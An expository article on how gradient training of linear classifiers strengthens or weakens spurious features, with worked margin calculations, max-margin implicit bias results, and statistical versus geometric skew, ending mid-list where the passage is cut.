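# How gradient training of linear classifiers strengthens informative features and weakens spurious ones

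## Linear classifiers, margins and how to tell whether a weight will grow or shrink

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each feature, a number describing the input, by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Gradient training finds the weights. It starts from initial weights, measures how badly the classifier does on labelled examples (the loss), shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats, often many thousands of times. Large neural networks learn by the same procedure, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) treats the linear classifier as a network with a single neuron and no activation function. Because each feature in a linear classifier has its own weight, a researcher can write down exactly how reliance on a feature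 changes from one step to the next. This makes linear classifiers a natural place to study a common failure, in which a model comes to rely on features that correlate with the label in the training data but stop doing so when the model is used.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with a thought experiment. A network is trained on labeled photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reached a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones. The idea goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which uses cows to illustrate how poorly recognition algorithms generalize to unfamiliar surroundings. That paper also introduced a dataset of camera-trap photographs for testing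 recognition at new locations.

### The margin, the loss and the gradient step

A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where x is the vector of features and w is the vector of weights. The label y is +1 or −1. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives an example in which the classifier tells cows from camels using two features. The first represents the animal's shape and is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, so it always agrees with the label. The second represents the background and is +B for grass and −B for sand, where B sets the feature's scale. For now, we set B = 1.

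The margin of an example is y(w·x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the prediction is more confident. Suppose the weights are w = (0.8, 0.6), with 0.8 on shape and 0.6 on background. A cow on grass has a margin of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and a cow on sand has a margin of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Camels have the same two margins, 1.4 on sand and 0.2 on grass. The classifier gets all four kinds of picture right, but the margin is seven times smaller in the minority group, where the background disagrees with the label, than in the majority group, where they agree. If the two weights were swapped, the classifier would get every minority example wrong, with a margin of −0.2.

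Training needs a loss that falls as the margin m rises. The two that dominate the theory are the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), and the exponential loss, e^(−m). At the margins above, the logistic loss is 0.22 for a majority example and 0.60 for a minority example. Neither loss reaches zero at any finite margin, however large. Ordinary training means gradient descent on the average of such a loss over the labelled examples; the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. One step replaces w by w + ηg, where η is the step size and g, the update direction, is minus the gradient of the average loss. Differentiating gives

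g = (1/n) Σ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

with aᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) for the logistic loss and aᵢ = e^(−mᵢ) for the exponential loss. Each example adds a multiple of yx to the weights, and the multiple gets smaller as the example's margin gets larger. At w = (0.8, 0.6) the logistic factor is 0.20 for a majority example and 0.45 for a minority example, so a cow on sand moves the weights more than twice as far as a cow on grass.

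Real problems have many features, so the analysis groups their weights into two blocks, w = (w₁, w₂). The weights in w₁ are for signal features, also called core, invariant or stable features, whose relation to the label holds in training and in use. The weights in w₂ are for spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not reliably in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core features as those whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and spurious features as those whose distribution given the label differs.

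This grouping is used only in the analysis, and gradient descent treats all coordinates alike. The blocks don't even have to correspond to separate coordinates. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that their results still hold after the feature space is rotated so that every coordinate mixes signal with spurious features.

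### Two meanings of "spurious"

The word "spurious" covers two situations, and a theorem about one need not apply to the other. In the cow example, the correlation between grass and cows is real within the training source, and more photographs from the same photographers would show it again, but it breaks down in pictures from elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that we do not expect to hold in the future as it held in the past. They add that the data may reveal it only through a difference between sources. For example, cows might stand in pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Shuffling the two sets together destroys that clue. Chen and colleagues study a simplified version, in which the spurious features correlate with the label in the labelled source data but are independent of it in the data where the classifier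 will be used.

A noise feature, by contrast, has no relation to the label in the population and correlates with it only by chance in a finite sample. *Adversarial Unlearning* (Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2022) uses "spurious" in this sense. It observes that a classifier from ordinary training unavoidably depends on such features, and depends on them more when there are few examples or many noise dimensions.

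If there are d noise features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of the label, the first gradient step from w = 0 adds to w₂ a multiple of the average of yx₂ over the n training examples. The expected squared length of that average is d/n. With eight noise features and 20 examples, its typical length is √(8/20), or about 0.63. The corresponding average for a signal feature whose mean is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other is only about 0.5, so after one step the vector of noise weights would usually be longer than the signal weight. With 2,000 examples, the typical length of the noise average drops to about 0.06. More data from the same source therefore reduces chance correlations, but not correlations that are built into the source, such as the one with grass.

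Definitions of these terms vary. Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that in statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. By that definition, the correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious because the phase of the moon drives both, even though the correlation is stable enough to use for prediction. Very few of the 65 machine-learning papers in the first round of their survey relied on a causal definition. Causation doesn't matter for the dynamics of training either, only whether the correlation persists. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that are already spurious in the true distribution of observations, such as that between kinds of bird and their backgrounds, from those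 that a particular dataset induces, such as that between a signature in the image and the label. It reserves "shortcut" for a spurious correlation that a model actually bases its decisions on. In the theory of linear classifiers, it is more convenient to define a shortcut as a spurious feature that predicts the label correctly for most training examples, whether or not the classifier has come to use it.

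### The growth test

Does a given step make the spurious weights longer or shorter? Write g₂ for the part of the update direction that acts on w₂, and expand the square:

‖w₂ + ηg₂‖² = ‖w₂‖² + 2η⟨g₂, w₂⟩ + η²‖g₂‖².

The last term is never negative. The middle term can have either sign, and it outweighs the last term when η is small because it scales with η rather than η². So for small η, the sign of the inner product ⟨g₂, w₂⟩ determines whether the block gets longer or shorter. If it is positive, the block gets longer for any step size. If it is negative, the block gets shorter if η is below −2⟨g₂, w₂⟩/‖g₂‖²; a larger step overshoots. The same test applies to w₁.

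For ordinary training the inner product has a plain reading. Inserting the formula for g gives

⟨g₂, w₂⟩ = (1/n) Σ aᵢ yᵢ(w₂·x₂ᵢ),

and yᵢ(w₂·x₂ᵢ) is just the part of an example's margin that comes from the spurious features. With w = (0.8, 0.6) it is +0.6 for each majority example and −0.6 for each minority example. Majority examples lengthen the background weight and minority examples shorten it, each in proportion to its factor, 0.20 or 0.45. The two sides balance when the majority group makes up about 69% of the data. If it makes up 60%, the next small step shrinks the background weight, and if it makes up 90%, the next step lengthens it.

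The test doesn't require labels or a particular loss. Chen and colleagues apply it to gradient descent that lowers predictive entropy on unlabelled data. Predictive entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty on an input and is highest when w·x = 0. Setlur and colleagues apply the test to gradient ascent that raises predictive entropy on deliberately altered inputs. The condition on ⟨g₂, w₂⟩ is the same in both cases, but the papers' inequalities look opposite because descent moves against the gradient and ascent moves along it. In descent, w₂ therefore shrinks when its inner product with the gradient is positive, while in ascent it shrinks when that product is negative.

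A negative sign guarantees a decrease, but possibly a tiny one. Both papers therefore prove something stronger, namely that ⟨g₂, w₂⟩ ≤ −c‖w₂‖² for some constant c > 0. Chen and colleagues also show that the update is never long compared with the block it acts on, ‖g₂‖ ≤ C‖w₂‖. Put both bounds into the expansion and it becomes

‖w₂ + ηg₂‖² ≤ (1 − 2ηc + η²C²)‖w₂‖².

For any η below 2c/C², the bracket is less than 1, so every step cuts the spurious block by at least a fixed proportion. But these bounds hold only for some weight vectors. Chen and colleagues require the classifier to be reasonably accurate on the new data already, and they must prove that the weights stay in the region where the bounds apply at every step.

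### Raw weight and share

Doubling the whole vector w does not change the sign of any prediction, so the classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of w. The length of w₂ alone therefore does not measure how much the classifier relies on spurious features. We call ‖w₂‖ the spurious weight and ‖w₂‖/‖w‖ the spurious share.

The two entropy papers rescale w to length 1 after each gradient step, so the spurious weight and the spurious share are the same number. Chen and colleagues do this because their loss depends on scale, and a longer w would lower it without changing any predictions. Setlur and colleagues note that nothing is lost by rescaling, since the best classifier in their setting has length 1.

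Renormalisation divides both blocks by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ratio r = ‖w₂‖/‖w₁‖. The spurious share equals r/√(1 + r²), which increases with r, so the share falls exactly when a step multiplies the length of w₂ by a smaller factor than the length of w₁. This can happen even when both blocks grow. In the cow example with a 90% majority, one logistic step with η = 0.1 takes w from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.822, 0.613). The shape weight grows by 2.8% and the background weight by 2.2%, so the spurious share falls from 0.600 to 0.598. The growth test on w₂ alone would show the increase in w₂ but not the fall in its share. Tracking the share requires comparing the proportional growth rates of the two blocks, which for small steps are ⟨g₂, w₂⟩/‖w₂‖² and ⟨g₁, w₁⟩/‖w₁‖².

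When the signal block grows and the spurious block shrinks by steady factors, the spurious share falls quickly. For example, if w again starts at (0.8, 0.6) and each step multiplies w₁ by 1.02 and w₂ by 0.95 before renormalisation, the first step gives (0.816, 0.570), which rescales to about (0.820, 0.573). The ratio w₂/w₁ starts at 0.75 and is multiplied by 0.95/1.02, about 0.931, at every step. It drops below 0.01 after 61 steps, below 0.001 after 94 and below 0.0001 after 126, so each further tenfold reduction takes about 32 steps.

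If the ratio starts at r₀ and every step multiplies it by at most q < 1, it falls below ε after about log(r₀/ε)/log(1/q) steps. The main theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Setlur and colleagues use this arithmetic to show that the number of steps needed to bring the spurious share down to ε grows only like log(1/ε), with a constant factor that depends on the data and can be large. The argument fails if the per-step factor approaches 1 during training, even if the share falls at every step.

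### Where ordinary training leads

In ordinary training, which has no renormalisation, the gap between weight and share becomes extreme. Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector gives every example a positive margin. Usually many directions do, and with more features than examples there can be infinitely many. The max-margin classifier is the smallest-norm weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It has this name because the distance from an example to the decision boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖, so once the smallest margin is fixed at 1, the shortest w puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example.

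The definition depends on the length of w, so the scale of the features matters. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a version of the cow problem in which the animal features are multiplied by 0.01 and the background features by 1. A classifier that uses only the animal features then needs very large weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent finds the max-margin direction without anyone asking for it. For any separable dataset, any starting point and any small enough step size, gradient descent on the logistic loss produces weights of the form

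w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin classifier and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets stays bounded. The direction w/‖w‖ therefore converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖, though very slowly. The result extends to the exponential loss and others with a similar tail. It belongs to gradient descent in particular: in an experiment by the same researchers the popular optimiser Adam also reached zero training error, but in a different direction.

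The reason lies in the factors aᵢ, and *Implicit Regularization and Margins* (Sutherland, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. Once w is long, an example's factor is close to e^(−m), and m grows in proportion to ‖w‖. If the direction stays at (0.8, 0.6), minority examples have margin 0.2 per unit of length and majority examples have 1.4. At length 1, the exponential-loss factor of a minority example is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times that of a majority example. At length 10, the ratio is e^12, about 160,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, contribute noticeably to the update, and w becomes in effect a positive combination of their vectors yx. A separating direction that is a positive combination of its own smallest-margin examples satisfies the conditions that characterise the max-margin classifier.

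The shape of the losses forces w to become long. If w* separates the data, each term aᵢ yᵢxᵢ of the update has a positive inner product with w*, so the update is never zero at a finite w. The loss can approach zero only as every margin, and therefore the length of w, goes to infinity.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same growth in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on validation images, which were held back from training, fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because larger weights make the network assign higher probabilities to the wrong answers it still gives.

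A growing w₂ does not by itself show that the classifier is relying more on the spurious feature. If the training data has no minority group, only cows on grass and camels on sand, the max-margin classifier is (0.5, 0.5), and ordinary training from zero gives each weight a value of roughly half of log t, which is about 3.5 after a thousand steps and 6.9 after a million. The spurious weight doubles over that period and keeps growing forever, but the spurious share stays at 0.71 from the first step. If ŵ puts no weight on the spurious features, the share tends to zero, but the raw spurious weight is whatever the remainder ρ(t) leaves there and need not shrink. Whether ŵ puts weight on them depends on the data. A spurious feature with a large enough scale can receive weight even when the signal alone would separate the classes.

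## Four-point data: ordinary training keeps the spurious weight while its share falls slowly

The cow-and-camel example becomes a complete training problem once we specify how often each kind of picture occurs. Nagarajan and colleagues set the signal feature x_inv equal to the label y. The spurious feature x_sp equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise, where p is at least 0.5 and below 1. With p = 0.9, nine cows in ten stand on grass. The data is called four-point because the inputs take only four values, (±1, ±B).

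This data set was chosen because the usual explanations for reliance on the background fail there. In most earlier theory, either the signal is noisy, so the background carries extra information about the label, or the spurious feature is as accurate as the signal and simpler to learn. Here the shape gives the label exactly, a straight line separates the classes by shape alone, and the background is wrong for a fraction 1 − p of the examples.

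The max-margin classifier ignores the background for every p below 1. Write w_inv and w_sp for the two weights. A margin of at least 1 on both groups requires

w_inv + B·w_sp ≥ 1 and w_inv − B·w_sp ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives w_inv ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0). The group proportions don't affect this solution, because one minority example imposes the same constraint as a thousand. Since gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction, the spurious share must eventually go to zero. Yet when Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 such examples, with B = 1 and a step size of 0.001, the share seemed to stall at a level that was higher for larger p.

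### The exact path of the two weights

The exponential loss makes the path easy to work out. Let the step size become very small, and let t be the number of steps times the step size. Starting from zero, the weights then follow

dw_inv/dt = e^(−w_inv) · [p e^(−B·w_sp) + (1 − p) e^(B·w_sp)]

dw_sp/dt = B e^(−w_inv) · [p e^(−B·w_sp) − (1 − p) e^(B·w_sp)].

At the start w_inv grows at speed 1 and w_sp at speed (2p − 1)B. All examples have the same loss at that point, so the majority outvotes the minority in proportion to its numbers. As w_sp grows, the majority margins rise above the minority margins and the second bracket shrinks. It reaches zero at

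w_sp = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2B).

Below this value, w_sp always increases, but it never crosses the value. This plateau is the balance point of the growth test, where the pull of the few minority examples cancels the pull of the many majority examples. As w_inv grows, it multiplies both pulls by the same factor e^(−w_inv), which slows w_sp down without moving the balance point. Nagarajan and colleagues describe later gradients as taking exponentially long to remove the spurious component that the early steps absorbed. On these data, later gradients never remove it, and its share falls only because w_inv keeps growing.

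Near the plateau, the first bracket approaches 2√(p(1 − p)), so w_inv approaches ln(2√(p(1 − p))·t). For B = 1, the majority margin is exactly ln(1 + 2pt) and the minority margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) at every t. The weight w_inv is half their sum, and w_sp is half their difference.

With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the spurious weight w_sp plateaus at ½ ln 9, about 1.10, and is already at 1.08 by t = 100. The signal weight w_inv is about ln(0.6t), which is 4.1 at t = 100 and 11.0 at t = 100,000. The ratio w_sp/w_inv starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.46 at t = 10 and 0.26 at t = 100, but it reaches 0.1 only near t = 10^5 and 0.05 near t = 6×10^9. Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time.

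With the experiment's step size of 0.001, t = 10^5 corresponds to a hundred million updates. At 64 updates per pass through the data, that is about 1.6 million epochs, so it makes sense that the share looked stuck. The per-step factor on the ratio gradually approaches 1, so the fast log(1/ε) step count from the previous section doesn't apply.

The delay depends heavily on the strength of the correlation, as the closed form shows for B = 1:

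| p | Ratio w_sp/w_inv at the start | Plateau of w_sp | Time t at which the ratio reaches 0.1 | Ratio at t = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 270 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 98,000 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.30 | 5×10^10 | 0.19 |

The ratio falls throughout the run, so on these data early stopping can only leave a larger spurious share.

Using the logistic loss changes little. For B = 1, each margin m satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 2pt for the majority, or 1 + 2(1 − p)t for the minority. This gives the same plateau and logarithmic growth. The one difference is that w_sp overshoots slightly. With p = 0.9, it peaks at about 1.14 near t = 55 and then falls back towards 1.10.

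A small scale B gives a high plateau, but w_sp approaches it extremely slowly, so the plateau formula alone understates the effect of B. A faint background feature gets little weight, and training then hardly reduces its share. With B = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the ratio starts at 0.080 and is still 0.079 at t = 17,000.

How slow the convergence looks also depends on the measure. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, uses the cosine of the angle between w and the max-margin direction, and proves that rough alignment, up to a level that depends on the data, comes much earlier than the long-run rate would predict. In the long run the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks only like 1/log² t, as Soudry and colleagues had already shown. In the example with p = 0.9, the cosine is 0.78 at the start, 0.97 at t = 100 and 0.995 at t =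 10^5. At a cosine of 0.995, the spurious weight is still one tenth as large as the signal weight.

### Theorem 2 and the name "statistical skew"

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a statistical skew. The majority group outnumbers the minority group, and gradient descent stopped at a finite time relies on the spurious feature even though the max-margin classifier does not. They distinguish it from a geometric skew, in which the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature too.

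Their Theorem 2 extends the result to signals with many dimensions. It assumes that the signal features are distributed identically in the majority and minority groups of the training set, which rules out a geometric skew. Gradient flow on the exponential loss, started from zero, then satisfies for large t

Ω( ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M ln(t + 1)) ) ≤ B·w_sp / |w_inv·x_inv| ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(t + 1) ).

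The middle term compares how much the spurious and the signal features contribute to the classifier's output on a training example. M is the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training example, c is 2(2M − 1)/B², and Ω and O mean "up to a constant factor". The proof bounds w_sp by the same plateau as above and takes the logarithmic growth of w_inv from Soudry and colleagues.

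That earlier result implied that the ratio could fall as slowly as 1/ln t. The dependence on p is new. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5, where the groups are equal, and increase with p.

On the four-point data with B = 1, M is 1 and c is 2. For p = 0.9, the proof's constants bound the ratio between about 0.12/ln(t + 1) and 2.2/ln(t + 1), while the exact solution gives 1.10/ln(0.6t). The theorem therefore gives the right rate, and its upper bound is within a factor of about two. The lower bound is about nine times too small, and it stays finite as p approaches 1, whereas the true plateau grows without limit.

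### When the leftover weight causes errors

A minority example is classified correctly when w_inv exceeds B·w_sp. With B = 1, this holds as soon as training starts, since the minority margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). With a larger B, the first steps can push the minority margins below zero, but only temporarily, because B·w_sp never exceeds ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and w_inv is at least ln(1 + 2√(p(1 − p))·t). For p = 0.9, every minority example is classified correctly by t = 3.3 for any B.

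Even a complete reversal of the correlation, with every cow on sand and every camel on grass, therefore causes no errors on these data. The classifier can make errors if the spurious feature is larger in use than it was in training. If its scale in use is B′, a disagreeing example has margin w_inv − B′·w_sp and is misclassified when B′ is greater than w_inv/w_sp. For p = 0.9 and B = 1, this threshold grows only logarithmically with training time, from 3.8 at t = 100 to 10 at t = 10^5.

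A weakened signal has the same effect as an enlarged background. Suppose an animal is partly hidden and its shape feature is 0.2 instead of 1. At t = 100, its margin on the wrong background is 0.2 × 4.12 − 1.08, or about −0.25, so the classifier gets it wrong. At t = 10^5, the margin is about 1.1 and the classifier gets it right, although w_sp has not shrunk.

### Duplicating the majority examples

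In real data, group imbalance usually comes with geometric skew, because a larger group contains more varied examples. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by copying examples. They made two versions of each image in a set, one in which a spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. Together, these versions form the control set. For the skewed set, they duplicated majority examples until the majority outnumbered the minority by about ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the constraints that define the max-margin classifier stay the same.

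They ran this test on neural networks with two image collections:

- **Binary MNIST.** The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The spurious feature is an extra image channel whose pixels are all on or all off. From 30,000 images they built a control set of 60,000 examples and a skewed set of 330,000, and trained a fully connected network for 50 epochs on each.
- **CIFAR-10.** The task has ten classes of small photographs, and the spurious feature is a pattern of coloured lines with one configuration per class. They paired each of 5,000 images with all ten configurations, which gave a control set of 50,000. Adding 405,000 copies of the matching pairs gave a skewed set of 455,000. They trained a residual network, a standard deep image classifier, for 200 epochs.

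In each case they trained with the feature at scale 0.1 and again at scale 1. They then changed the scale at test time and measured accuracy separately on examples where the feature agreed with the label and on those where it disagreed. On both collections, the network trained on the skewed set was less robust to these changes.

Since the number of epochs was fixed, training on the skewed sets also involved more updates, 5.5 times as many for MNIST and about nine times as many for CIFAR-10. In the linear theory, extra updates lower the spurious share, so the longer training is unlikely to explain the result. The CIFAR-10 control network was not fully robust either, although its data had neither kind of skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect a further cause specific to how neural networks learn representations.

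They also tested a linear classifier on a table of 20 personal features used to estimate obesity. By duplicating rows, they made the use of public transport spuriously correlated with the label in two data sets of 500 rows each. The majority group made up 75% of one set and 85% of the other. Over 10,000 epochs, the share of the transport weight declined very slowly towards its final value near zero, and more slowly at 85% than at 75%. With their step size of 0.01 and batches of 32, 10,000 epochs amount to a t of only about 1,600.

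### Changing the step size, the penalty or the optimiser

Once w_sp is at its plateau, the ratio falls only as fast as w_inv grows, and w_inv grows slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Dividing each gradient by the current loss prevents this slowdown. On the four-point data, the weights still follow exactly the same path, but w_inv grows at speed 1, so after time s the ratio is about 1.10/s for p = 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio reaches 0.1 after about 110 updates, compared with a million for ordinary training. It reaches 0.01 after 1,100 updates, whereas ordinary training would need t of about 10^48.

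General results agree with this calculation. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that with a fixed step size, the smallest margin per unit of weight length is within order 1/log t of its maximum after t steps. On the four-point data, that gap is roughly the ratio w_sp/w_inv. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) reports a gap of order 1/t for gradient descent with adjustable step sizes, and an even faster rate with a form of momentum. Bao notes that the slow alignment improves only with very large steps that approach normalised gradient descent, in which every update has the same length.

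*Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that a very large constant step can reduce the logistic loss much faster. In an easy case that includes the four-point data with B ≤ 1, no margin ever decreases, and one sufficiently large step of size η brings the loss below 1/η.

But w can point in very different directions at the same low loss. With p = 0.9, B = 1 and η = 100, the first step takes the weights from zero to (50, 40), where the loss is about 0.0000045 and the ratio is 0.8. Training with small steps reaches the same loss near t = 220,000, with a ratio of about 0.09. The large step makes every margin so big that the gradient almost vanishes, so the ratio is still 0.69 after a million more steps with the same η.

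In experiments on deep networks, by contrast, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* finds that larger step sizes reduce reliance on spurious features across many image data sets and network types. In its proposed mechanism, the network predicts from the spurious feature early in training and misclassifies minority examples. Large steps make the weights grow fast, so the network becomes very confident in these mistakes, the minority examples dominate the loss, and their gradients reduce the network's reliance on the spurious feature. In experiments with one residual network, accuracy on balanced test data correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training.

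The four-point data can reproduce this mechanism if B is large enough that the minority is misclassified after the first step. With B = 2, p = 0.9 and η = 100, the first step gives weights (50, 80) and a minority margin of −110. Three more steps, driven almost entirely by minority examples, take the weights to (80, 20), and the ratio drops from 1.6 to 0.25. Every margin is then large, so the weights almost stop changing. With B = 1 the minority is never misclassified, so this correction doesn't occur.

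Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of w, as a remedy for statistical skews because they say it speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. On the four-point data, however, weight decay leaves some spurious weight. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and B = 1, the majority margin a and minority margin b settle where a·e^a = 2p/λ and b·e^b = 2(1 − p)/λ. For p = 0.9 and λ = 0.0001, this gives weights of about (6.8, 0.96) and a ratio of 0.14. Training without a penalty passes that ratio near t = 4,000. A weaker penalty brings the final weights closer to the max-margin direction, but only logarithmically in 1/λ, so reducing λ to 0.000001 lowers the final ratio only to 0.09. Their other suggestion, oversampling the minority group until p = 0.5, sets the spurious weight's plateau to zero.

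The optimiser also changes the path. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, and researchers often approximate it by sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. On the four-point data with B = 1, sign descent first makes both weights the same size, even if p is only 0.51. Then w_sp hovers around its plateau while w_inv keeps growing at a constant rate, so the ratio w_sp/w_inv falls like one over the number of steps.

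In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) show that Adam with a decaying step size, on linear models, maximises a margin that measures the length of w by its largest entry. For the four-point data, that solution is again (1, 0). But for linear networks with more than two layers and a constant step size, they prove that no such fixed rule determines the final direction, which can depend on the initial weights, so the spurious share is no longer guaranteed to vanish eventually.

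Muon, a newer optimiser, equalises the strength of an update across the directions in a weight matrix. A binary linear classifier has only one row of weights, so without momentum Muon reduces to normalised gradient descent, and the ratio falls quickly. In larger models its effect on spurious features is mixed. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a convolutional network on digits that each had an added pixel whose position indicated the label. They compared the best accuracy each optimiser reached on digits without the pixel. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright. They attribute this to gradient descent learning the stronger feature first, which helps when the digit is stronger and hurts when the pixel is.

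## A large-scale shortcut among many noise features: the max-margin classifier relies on the shortcut

On the four-point data, longer training always lowers the spurious share because the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the background. On other data, the max-margin classifier puts weight on the spurious feature. Gradient descent then converges to a direction that relies on that feature, and further training can't remove the reliance.

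The max-margin classifier is the shortest vector that reaches the required margins. If some examples show the signal only faintly, using the signal for every example requires a long vector. A classifier can instead use the shortcut for the majority group and handle the few minority examples some other way. If the resulting vector is shorter, the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut, even when the signal alone would classify every example correctly.

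### Geometric skew

Suppose the animals' shapes vary in clarity. In the majority group, the least clear animal has a shape feature of only 0.1 times its label, while in the minority group the least clear one has a shape feature of 1 times its label. The background has scale B = 1. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 10 to give every example a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier instead solves

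0.1·w_inv + w_sp = 1 and w_inv − w_sp = 1,

which gives weights of about (1.82, 0.82). This vector has length 2.0, a fifth of the cost, and it classifies every training example correctly. But it gets a new cow on sand wrong if the cow's shape feature is below 0.45.

The minority group lacks unclear animals because it is small. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that shape and background are independent given the label, so a cow on sand is as likely to be unclear as a cow on grass. If one animal in a thousand is unclear, a sample of 980 majority examples will often include one, but a sample of 20 minority examples usually won't. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the max-margin classifier has to be longer when there are more training examples, both on MNIST digits and on two classes of CIFAR-10, and they suspect that such rare, hard examples are the reason.

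Let w_all be the shortest signal-only vector that gives all training examples a margin of at least 1, and w_min the shortest one that does so for the minority examples alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between their lengths a geometric skew. In the example above, w_all has length 10 and w_min has length 1.

The predicted failure occurred in the table of personal features used to estimate obesity. In a training set where public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10, the max-margin classifier had a spurious share of 0.12, compared with 0.008 on the original data. Its accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where public transport use agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. A small spurious share can therefore cause many errors when the signal is spread over many features.

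Their Theorem 1 bounds the spurious weight by the size of the skew. For κ = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and B = 1, it gives

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1.

The lower bound is positive only if κ is below 1/4. The proof supports a stronger bound, roughly 1 − 2κ when w_all is long, which is positive up to about κ = 1/2. The lower bound comes from a classifier that combines the shortcut with w_min. The max-margin classifier can't be longer than this one, which limits how much it can use the signal. The upper bound holds because any positive spurious weight lowers the minority margins, and the signal must compensate.

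In the two-feature example, the spurious weight is exactly (1 − κ)/(1 + κ), which shows how tight these bounds are. In the table below, the shape feature is fixed at 1 for the least clear minority example and equals κ for the least clear majority example.

| κ | Exact w_sp | Lower bound as stated | Lower bound from the proof | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 | 3 |
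| 0.5 | 0.33 | none | none | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | none | none | 0.25 |

Reversing the background of a majority-type example lowers its margin by 2w_sp, so an example with a training margin of 1 is misclassified if w_sp exceeds 1/2. In this worked example, that happens when κ is below 1/3. The stated lower bound guarantees it only when κ is below 1/16, and the upper bound rules it out only when κ is above 2/3.

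Many weak spurious features can together create a geometric skew, even without a single strong shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues also consider a large number D of such features, each agreeing with the label slightly more often than not. The sum of these features separates the training data almost perfectly, so it acts like one shortcut with no minority group, and the ratio of spurious to signal weight grows at least in proportion to √D. They tested this on MNIST digits by adding an image channel whose pixels each agreed with the label 55% or 60% of the time. When they completely reversed the pixels' relation to the label, test accuracy dropped to zero.

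### Memorising the minority with noise

Noise features give a linear classifier another way to fit the minority group using only small weights, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their inputs have the form x = (Bz, y, δ). The shortcut Bz and the signal y follow the same pattern as in the four-point data, with B greater than 1. The added δ consists of d − 2 independent noise features with mean 0 and variance 1.

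In high dimensions, a linear classifier can use the noise features to raise its margin on one training example while barely changing its margins on the others. The noise vector δᵢ of example i has squared length of about d, while its inner product with another example's noise vector is typically about √d in size. Adding αyᵢδᵢ to the noise weights therefore raises the margin of example i by about αd and changes the other margins by about α√d, which for d = 300 is 300α compared with 17α. Fitting an example this way is memorisation, because the adjustment doesn't help with new examples.

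An idealised budget that ignores the inner products between different noise vectors shows what this costs. Suppose the signal contributes s to every margin and the shortcut contributes 1 − s to the majority margins, which brings them to 1. The shortcut lowers the minority margins by 1 − s, so each of the k minority examples needs a noise contribution of 2(1 − s). The squared lengths are then

- s² for the signal weight,
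- (1 − s)²/B² for the shortcut weight,
- 4k(1 − s)²/d for the noise weights.

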